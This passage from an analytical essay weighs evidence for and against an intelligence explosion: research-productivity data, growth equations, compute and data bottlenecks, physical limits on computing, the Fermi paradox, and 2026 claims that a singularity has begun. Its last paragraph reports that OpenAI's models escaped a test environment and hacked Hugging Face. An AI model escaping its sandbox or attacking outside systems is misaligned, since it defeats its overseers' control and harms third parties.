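The anthropologist Joseph Tainter had made a broader version of the claim in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, specialists and infrastructure. They make the most rewarding additions first, so later ones take more resources and bring smaller benefits. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, but the cost of governing and defending the empire kept rising after the plunder ran out. Tainter saw the same pattern in scientific research. If he is right, a civilisation could stop well short of technological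 maturity because the next advance no longer seemed worth the resources it would take. His argument is qualitative, though, and does not show how quickly returns fall.

### Measuring the fall in research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, is the standard source on whether discoveries are getting harder. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, a constant number of researchers would produce a constant rate of growth. They tested this on the whole economy and on particular industries, including computers, agriculture and medicine, according to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017). In every case, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen.

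Computer chips are their best-known case. Keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, quotes the corresponding decline in research productivity as about 7% a year. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports a more general finding from the working-paper version, that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

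Other studies find a similar pattern in farming and medicine. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) cites research on farming in developed countries from 1971 to 1991, when inflation-adjusted research spending rose by more than 60% but growth in yields per acre fell by 15%. It also cites figures showing that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in America in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Some of that fall probably reflects stricter rules for clinical trials rather than greater difficulty in discovering drugs.

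A commentary on the 2017 version, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is not surprising that it takes more people than the first. Whether ideas have become "harder to find" depends on whether one counts percentage or absolute gains.

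The objection does not reduce the research effort required, but it suggests a more useful measure for a self-improving machine, which is how many times the technology doubles when research effort doubles.

### Jones's equation and its two brakes

The 1995 equation that Ord built on answers this. Its author, Charles Jones, was also one of Bloom's co-authors. Written out, with ^ marking a power, it is

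d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each one is. Duplicated effort (λ) and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas (β) both slow progress.

If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology lowers the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve by 29%. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays constant, growth keeps slowing. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially anyway because the number of researchers has grown too.

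If AI supplies the researchers, their number is *C* × *A*, where *A* is now the efficiency of the software and *C* is a fixed stock of computing power. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

As before, growth runs away only if λ is larger than β. The table shows one case where λ is larger and one where it is smaller. In both, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes one year.

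| Doublings of efficiency | β = 0.5: year reached | β = 1: year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 20.2 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 100.9 |

If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, and efficiency would become infinite after about 5.3 years. If β is 1, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so progress slows but never stops, and the twentieth doubling comes a century after the start.

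λ and β are hard to measure separately because technology has no natural unit, but their ratio is easier to measure. If technology grows at a steady rate, growth in research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of discovery, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio λ/β is therefore the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort, and it must be greater than one for a runaway to occur.

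At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density, which is far above the threshold. Although chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity, growth would have run away if they had been able to do the research and their research labour had grown in step with their density. Solomonoff and Moravec assumed something close to this.

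In the economy as a whole, by contrast, living standards double every 35 years if they grow by about 2% a year, while research effort has to double every 13 years to sustain that growth. Each doubling of effort then brings only about 0.4 of a doubling in living standards. Falling research productivity is compatible with either result, so we need data on AI itself.

### Estimates for AI software

Most of this work concerns a "software intelligence explosion", a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without any growth in computing power or human staff. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. They divided the growth rate of software efficiency in several fields by the growth rate of research inputs and got ratios between 1 and 4.

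Later in 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled such an explosion in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and for computer vision, in which programs learn to interpret images. Ege Erdil and colleagues had made an estimate in 2024 for computer chess, which has the best data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) collects these figures and adds a new one.

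| Source | Basis | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

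Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reviewed the evidence available in early 2025 and found it inconclusive, but considered a runaway plausible enough that developers should prepare for one.

Agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the papers by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden both draw heavily on one set of estimates from 2024. More importantly, companies were buying more computing power in the same years that they hired more researchers, so some of the gains in efficiency may have come from bigger experiments. If so, a ratio based on staff alone overstates the researchers' contribution. All the figures describe the past, so we can't tell from them whether returns will fall as software approaches whatever limits it has.

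### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to how these models count researchers. Jones's equation treats research labour as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a good one.

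He therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks depend on one another, so a surplus of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

Efficiency gains alone can raise research output only so far, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another, if AI could do half of them, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. Capability gains alone are also limited, because they spread the same chips over more tasks without adding any AI labour. If the chips supplied as much labour as the human staff, for instance, total output could at most double, however many tasks AI learned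 to do.

A runaway in this model requires efficiency to rise fast enough and the share of human-only tasks to shrink fast enough. Suppose that raising technology by 1% raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ%, and let σ measure how easily tasks can replace one another. With λ and β as in Jones's equation, the conditions are λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β. Each can be rewritten as a ratio of growth rates that must exceed 1.

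Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth. The most relevant is that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The pooled figure is about 2.5 a year. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithm of the pooled figure to that of staff growth is 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the required minimum of 2.

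Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then assumes that long tasks become rarer at a steady rate, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

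To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of runs, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that the 49% is a share of runs, based on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, and not the probability of an explosion.

He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, as it was in 80% of the runs. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency gains matters more than all the other uncertainties together. An explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten.

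The data and the model have other weaknesses, most of which Tadepalli points out. The staff figures mostly start in late 2022, but the figures for the cost of running AI cover only April 2024 to November 2025. In his model, AI can never do every research task, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher counts merely as more efficient. The capability estimate relies on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR assembled for testing, and these tasks may not resemble what AI researchers spend their time on. The model's most serious omission is computing power for experiments.

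### Bottlenecks

An AI company needs chips to test its ideas as well as to run its AI researchers. If the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and the number of chips for experiments stays the same, research output could rise a great deal or hardly at all. The result depends on how easily researchers can substitute for chips, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose researchers and experimental computing power matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2 and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output less than doubles, and further researchers add almost nothing.

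*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out how the condition for an explosion depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, λ still only has to exceed β. If it is exactly 1, λ times the weight of researchers in research output has to exceed β. With a weight of one half, λ has to be more than twice β, a ratio that no central estimate in the table above reaches. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

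The answer therefore depends heavily on how easily computing power and research labour can substitute for each other, which nobody knows well. According to Tadepalli, estimates of this elasticity range from no substitution at all to fairly easy substitution.

Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers would economise on whatever was scarce. With plenty of AI labour and few chips, they could think longer before each experiment, test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from old results. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. If the computing power needed for an experiment fell as fast as that needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips would support more of both, and the condition would again be that λ exceeds β.

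This seems to me the best reply available, but it assumes that small experiments are informative enough. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one. If researchers have to test important ideas at full scale, and full scale keeps growing, more efficient algorithms may not reduce the compute those tests need.

Outside computing, the scarce input is often time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that advance by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test takes just as long. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. An ordinary agent that recognises a useful one 10% of the time, and otherwise guesses, picks a useful hypothesis in 19% of its tests. An agent that recognises one 90% of the time picks a useful hypothesis in 91% of its tests,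 so it advances 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its advantage approaches a limit of ninefold.

When each test took 100 times as long, as in a physical laboratory, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting. These limits follow largely from Luuk's assumptions. A real superintelligence might design more informative tests, run many at once or replace some with simulations, but it could not finish a five-year study of a drug's effects in a week. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, which include a good deal of AI research.

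Building factories is slower still. Making more chips requires mines, power stations, manufacturing equipment and semiconductor plants that cost billions of dollars each. Thorstad thinks AI may well speed up each of these, but not thousands of times over overnight. He borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to show how much one slow step matters. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. A software explosion by definition uses existing chips, so slow factories wouldn't prevent it from starting, but they could limit how far it went.

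Training data could run short as well. Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and people can write only so fast. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own practice material, because a computer can check whether a proof or a program works. Some questions, such as what effects a new drug has, can be answered only by experiment, so getting more data requires running more experiments.

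### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad, a philosopher, combines diminishing returns and bottlenecks with three further arguments. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He begins by arguing that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough. He adds that even exponential growth may be too slow, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. This is a reasonable demand to make of anyone who predicts superintelligence within days. It is a weaker objection to more modest forecasts, because a thousandfold rise in twenty years would be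 very fast by historical standards, and the past jumps in economic growth that Hanson records are some precedent for a large acceleration.

Thorstad compares diminishing returns in research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. AI researchers might be better at handling large bodies of knowledge, but they would face the same shortage of easy fish. Jones's equation already includes this effect, in β. Discoveries can get steadily harder to make and still come faster, provided that each one leads to enough extra researchers. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for the singularity build in diminishing returns, but he expects even a small rate of decline to add up over many cycles. It does, but the growth of the workforce adds up too, so the ratio of the two matters more than either alone.

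His argument from physical constraints uses Moore's law. Engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Any route to greater machine intelligence will eventually meet limits like these. Few of his opponents deny this, but they dispute how far away the limits are and whether better software could achieve a great deal on existing hardware first.

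Thorstad's most original argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in each of five fields: chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

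Part of this result comes from the choice of scale, since steady gains in chess rating mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply another measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody had done so when he wrote. METR's time horizon, first published in 2025, is a candidate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. But it only partly meets the challenge, because it covers a limited range of tasks and more than half of its growth came from additional computing power.

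Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, can't show that returns will stay as high over many generations of machines. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

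In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

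Thorstad finds little support for the claim that recalcitrance is low. He accepts that developers could improve a simulated brain, train AI on more text or buy better hardware, but sees no reason to expect an explosion from any of these. He thinks Bostrom's suggestion that a single clever insight might be enough restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also appeals to history. He imagines that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, in line with Moore's law and improvements in software. Thorstad answers that the research needed for each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and that intelligence does not grow in proportion to chip density.

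Correcting for research effort lowers the exponent in Bostrom's growth model only from 2 to about 1.8, if density doubles five times for each doubling of effort and no work is duplicated. That is still high enough for runaway growth. Thorstad's other objection is much harder to answer, because nobody has shown that a machine with twice the computing power can do twice as much to improve its successor.

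## How far do physics and mathematics let technology go?

Research could become too difficult for progress to continue long before technology reached any physical limit. Physicists can calculate several of those limits from a few constants of nature. No technology can grow without end, but the limits on computing are so far beyond today's machines that computers could still improve enormously. Mathematics also limits what any mind, human or machine, could work out or predict.

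### The physical limits on computing

| Limit | What it restricts | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | Energy needed to erase one bit | *kT* ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | Computing speed | *mc*²/*h* | 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for 1 kg |
| Lloyd's limit | Computing speed | 2*mc*²/(π*ħ*) | 5.43 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for 1 kg |
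| Bekenstein's bound | Information in a sphere | 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg in one litre |
| Speed of light | Speed of any signal | *c* | 300,000 km a second |

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. Planck's constant, *h*, comes from quantum mechanics, and *ħ* is *h* divided by 2π. *R* is the radius of the sphere, *m* is its mass, and *E* is its energy, including the energy *mc*² of its mass.

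Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Under the laws of motion, two different states never merge into one. When a computer resets a memory cell to 0, the record of whether the cell held a 0 or a 1 must therefore pass into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. Experimenters measured this heat in 2012. Some philosophers of science call the usual derivation circular, but most physicists accept the principle.

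An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each calculation therefore uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 170 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one calculation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum.

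The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, each uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 700,000 times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Other estimates of the brain's speed are a hundred times lower, which would mean each calculation uses a hundred times as much energy. Nobody knows what in the brain corresponds to one calculation on a chip, so energy figures for the two are not strictly comparable, but neither seems close to Landauer's limit.

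Conventional chips could still reach that limit within a lifetime. A factor of 170,000 is a little over 17 doublings, so if energy efficiency doubled every two and a half years, chips would reach the limit in about 43 years. In practice the gains would end sooner, because the minimum applies only to infinitely slow erasure and faster erasure uses more energy.

Cooling a computer to 3 degrees above absolute zero cuts the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to a hundredth of what it is at room temperature, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat out into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. A computer in cold surroundings, such as deep space, would not need the refrigerator.

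A better way around the limit is to avoid erasing anything. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in reversible steps, so that its earlier state can always be recovered. Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for such steps. But real computers make errors and have to erase the record of each one they correct, which releases some heat.

The limits on speed come from quantum mechanics. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, derived his limit from the uncertainty principle, but critics said he had misread how the principle relates energy to time. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, for instance from 0 to 1. One kilogram of matter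 contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives the figure in the table, exactly four times Bremermann's. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total speed, because each one runs proportionately slower.

Lloyd calls a one-kilogram, one-litre computer at these limits the "ultimate laptop". It would have to convert all its matter into energy, so its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. He compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

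He also considers a less violent machine, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. For comparison, a large hard disk holds a little over 10¹⁴ bits.

Gravity may tighten these limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the maximum for the ultimate laptop a thousand times lower than Lloyd's if it performs many operations at once, and a billion times lower if it performs them one at a time. For the machine made of ordinary matter, the maximum falls only to about 10³⁹ operations a second.

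In practice, heat would probably be a problem long before speed. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram machine would give off 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts, about 240 times the sunlight the whole Earth absorbs. Only an almost perfectly reversible computer could run anywhere near that fast.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information fits into a region of a given size and energy. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is far lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counts the states that known particles could take up. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's bound. The bound is still a strong reason to reject literally infinite intelligence, because it means a machine of finite size and energy has a finite number of possible states.

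The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal takes about 42 milliseconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth. In that time, a machine that thought a million times faster than a person could do almost 12 hours' worth of human thinking. A very large, fast computer would therefore work more like a society of separate minds than like one mind.

The same limit eventually rules out exponential growth, even for a civilisation that spreads into space. The volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out. At that rate, the volume takes another 26 years to double after 100 years of expansion, and another 2,600 years after 10,000.

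### How long could energy use keep growing?

On Earth, exponential growth would reach a limit much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated how long a planet could remain habitable if its inhabitants' energy use grew exponentially.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of 20 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, and the Earth reflects about 30% of it. The planet therefore absorbs about 121,000 terawatts, about 6,000 times what people use. At 2.3% growth a year, which is roughly tenfold a century, human energy use would match the absorbed sunlight in about 380 years. Balbi and Lingam put average growth since 1800 at about 2%, and at that rate it would take 440 years.

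The Earth would become uninhabitable before then. Balbi and Lingam use a simple energy balance, in which the planet warms until it radiates away as much heat as it receives. They consider two levels of warming: about 6°C, which might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and about 42°C, which might make the planet lose its liquid water. The table applies their energy balance to growth from today's 20 terawatts.

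| Annual growth | Years to 6°C of warming | Years to 42°C of warming | Years to match absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | 840 | 880 |
| 2% | 320 | 420 | 440 |
| 2.3% | 280 | 370 | 380 |
| 3% | 210 | 280 | 290 |

Balbi and Lingam calculate that if a planet's energy use grew by around 1% a year, waste heat would make it uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its industrial era. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect, so it would happen even if the energy supply released no carbon dioxide. On Earth, waste heat currently adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases.

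Their model treats the whole planet as a single point and leaves out atmospheric changes, which would probably make the warming worse. But the dates depend only weakly on such details, because the growth is exponential. At 2.3% growth, cutting waste heat tenfold would gain only about a century.

Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone uses it first, so solar panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. But if energy demand grew 2.3% a year, in about 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

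The calculation proves that energy use cannot keep growing this way on Earth. It is not a forecast that people will overheat the planet. Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes: a civilisation destroys itself, stops increasing its energy use, or moves its energy-intensive activities into space. They add that a civilisation might also block some of the incoming sunlight.

An intelligence explosion would make this problem arise sooner. In Hanson's scheme, the next jump in economic growth might make the economy double every three months. If energy use doubled as fast, then in a little over three years it would match the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight. An explosion confined to software would not reach this limit, but one that filled the Earth with factories would soon have to slow down, become far more efficient or expand beyond the planet.

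### What could no intellect do?

Some questions have definite answers that no computer program can reliably find. The best known example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method works for every program.

Suppose a program called Checker could always correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write another program, called Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of the result. If Checker's answer is that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Checker is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. A superintelligence could still work out whether many particular programs will stop, but it could not have a method that is guaranteed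 to work for all of them.

Other problems are solvable in principle but seem to need impossible amounts of work. Breaking a code by trying every possible key is one example. If each trial took a single step, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, would get through all 256-bit keys in about two and a half minutes, but would need about 5 × 10⁷¹ years for 512-bit keys. When the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even a vastly faster computer can handle only a slightly larger problem.

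But some problems can be solved without trying every possibility. A round trip through 60 cities has about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, far too many to check. Yet in 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest, using methods that rule out huge numbers of routes at once. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem of this type, but nobody has proved it. Superhuman mathematicians might find better methods for the cases that matter in practice, or prove that no fast general method exists.

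Chaotic systems limit prediction in a similar way, because small errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by only about 40. The real gains would be smaller, because errors in the smallest air movements grow much faster. Some long-range forecasts are still possible. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

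Reasoning also cannot replace every experiment. Physicists have several theories of what dark matter is made of, and more than one fits all the data from telescopes and detectors. A superintelligence might work out which experiment would decide between them, but someone would still have to carry it out.

Ord concludes that even a perfect reasoner would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. It could also lose a sufficiently unfair contest. In chess, for example, a perfect player with only a king will lose to an ordinary club player with a king and a queen.

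These limits undermine stories in which a superintelligence can deduce or predict anything. They are only weak evidence that machines can't greatly surpass people, because people face the same limits and nobody has shown that human ability is close to them.

### Why progress might stall far lower

An intelligence explosion might also stop well before it reached any law of physics or mathematics. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

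- **Intelligence itself.** Even the best possible reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything.
- **Resources.** The best algorithms on the best hardware would still have only one star to power them, out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, until the machines could spread further.
- **Type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of computing power than some other method would.
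- **Training data.** Existing data leave out a great deal, including skills that people can't put into words and knowledge that depends on local context.
- **The starting system.** The AI that begins the process may have shortcomings that stop it before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

The lowest limit stops progress first. Ord suggests that, even with unlimited computing power, current methods might plateau on tasks where a computer can't check the result. A system built with these methods could be superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at judging which political compromise will last.

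Some of these limits may be temporary. A limit on silicon chips would last only until someone developed a better kind of hardware, which would start another S-curve. But if the machines were not capable enough to invent it, people would have to, and progress would slow to roughly its old pace until they did.

Ord also warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. An explosion that ran out of data might produce something much more limited than the perfectly rational mind forecasters sometimes imagine. Technological maturity, where almost nothing useful remains to invent, would be even further off.

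### Does a ceiling rule out a singularity?

Jeff Hawkins, an American computer designer and brain researcher, has argued that a singularity is impossible because there are limits to how large and fast a computer can be. He accepts that computers that designed better computers might speed up progress for a while, but he thinks people would end up in the same place, only somewhat sooner.

He is right that growth can't be literally infinite, but hardly anyone who works on growth models expects it to be. The unpredictable change Vinge had in mind could happen before growth reaches a limit.

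Developing the same technologies sooner can also be a very large change. If machines invented in ten years what would have taken people a thousand, the final list of inventions might be the same, but people would have much less time to adapt their laws or correct mistakes.

How much a ceiling matters depends on its height and on how fast machines approach it. Ord points out that the ceiling may be many orders of magnitude above the starting point. At four doublings a year, a ceiling at twice the starting level would end an explosion after about three months, and the rest of the world might barely notice. A ceiling at a million times the starting level would allow years of rapid growth.

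If physical limits were the only constraint, computing power could rise enormously. Suppose all the power humanity now uses, about 20 terawatts, went into computers running at Landauer's minimum energy per erased bit. If each calculation erased a thousand bits and a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the computers could match the raw calculating power of about 7 × 10¹⁴ brains, or more than 80,000 for every person alive. Engineers may never get close to that minimum, but even a thousandth of that calculating power would equal more than 80 brains per person.

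Computing power is only loosely related to intelligence, as Thorstad argues, so the limit on useful intelligence could be much lower than the limit on computing. There are still some reasons to think it is well above human level. Nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most, more than two million times slower than light, and the skull limits the size of the brain. Chess programs now play far better than any human champion, although people once seemed very strong at the game. These examples don't show how much room there is to improve on human performance in science or politics.

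Hawkins's objection therefore argues against an endless explosion but not against a large one. Anyone who expects a large one still has to show that lower limits, such as those set by data and algorithms, would not stop it early, and knowing the physical limits doesn't help to show this.

### Does the silence of the sky point to a low limit?

Astronomers have found no confirmed sign of alien technology. This might seem to be independent evidence that technology has a low limit, because if it could advance enormously, some older civilisation should have built something visible by now or sent machines across the galaxy. The apparent conflict between this lack of evidence and the large number of planets where civilisations could have arisen is known as the Fermi paradox.

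In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes a "radical mundanity" explanation. He assumes that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, and that technology levels off somewhat above ours, without another leap as large as harnessing electricity. In his account, none of these civilisations can build, or wants to build, a structure that surrounds a star to capture its light, and none runs powerful radio beacons for millions of years.

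Corbet supports the idea of a plateau by citing the slowing of Moore's law and a study which found that papers and patents are becoming less disruptive. He adds that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979, so a civilisation with a stable population may have little reason to seek vastly more power. He thinks a technological singularity may not occur, or that it would affect the virtual world far more than the physical one.

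He also has to explain why nobody has filled the galaxy with self-copying probes, even though such probes might not need very advanced technology. He answers that each civilisation gets bored with meeting others at its own level, and fears that its probes might turn dangerous. In his example, the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, and each gives up after meeting 100 others. If its probes spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilisation would stop after about 1.85 million years and would have explored about 0.1% of the galaxy.

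Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of his argument. Either civilisations have to be common enough to lose interest in one another, or every one of them has to decide against sending such probes, since a single exception could fill the galaxy with them.

The silence is also poor evidence for a limit on technology because other explanations account for it equally well. If humanity were the only technological civilisation in the galaxy, the sky would be silent however far technology could go. Corbet prefers not to assume that we are exceptional, but this is a principle rather than an observation. Our own existence is little evidence of how often civilisations arise, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave about the evolution of intelligence. Corbet also notes that astronomers have searched only a small part of the range of possible signals.

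The proposal is at least testable, since finding an alien beacon or a structure around a star would refute it. But even if Corbet is right, the limit he proposes could be far above present technology. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so a civilisation could increase its energy use a thousandfold, or automate all its research, and still be invisible to our telescopes.

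## Has a singularity begun?

Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that a singularity had begun. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has been improving its AI about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Much of the extra speed seems to come from AI itself. But the measurements cover one company and tasks that are easy to score, people still direct the research, and a year of data can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

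### The claims and the replies

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious, speaking in May of the "foothills" of the singularity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said he had been waiting for this his whole life and expected it to be hugely positive. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

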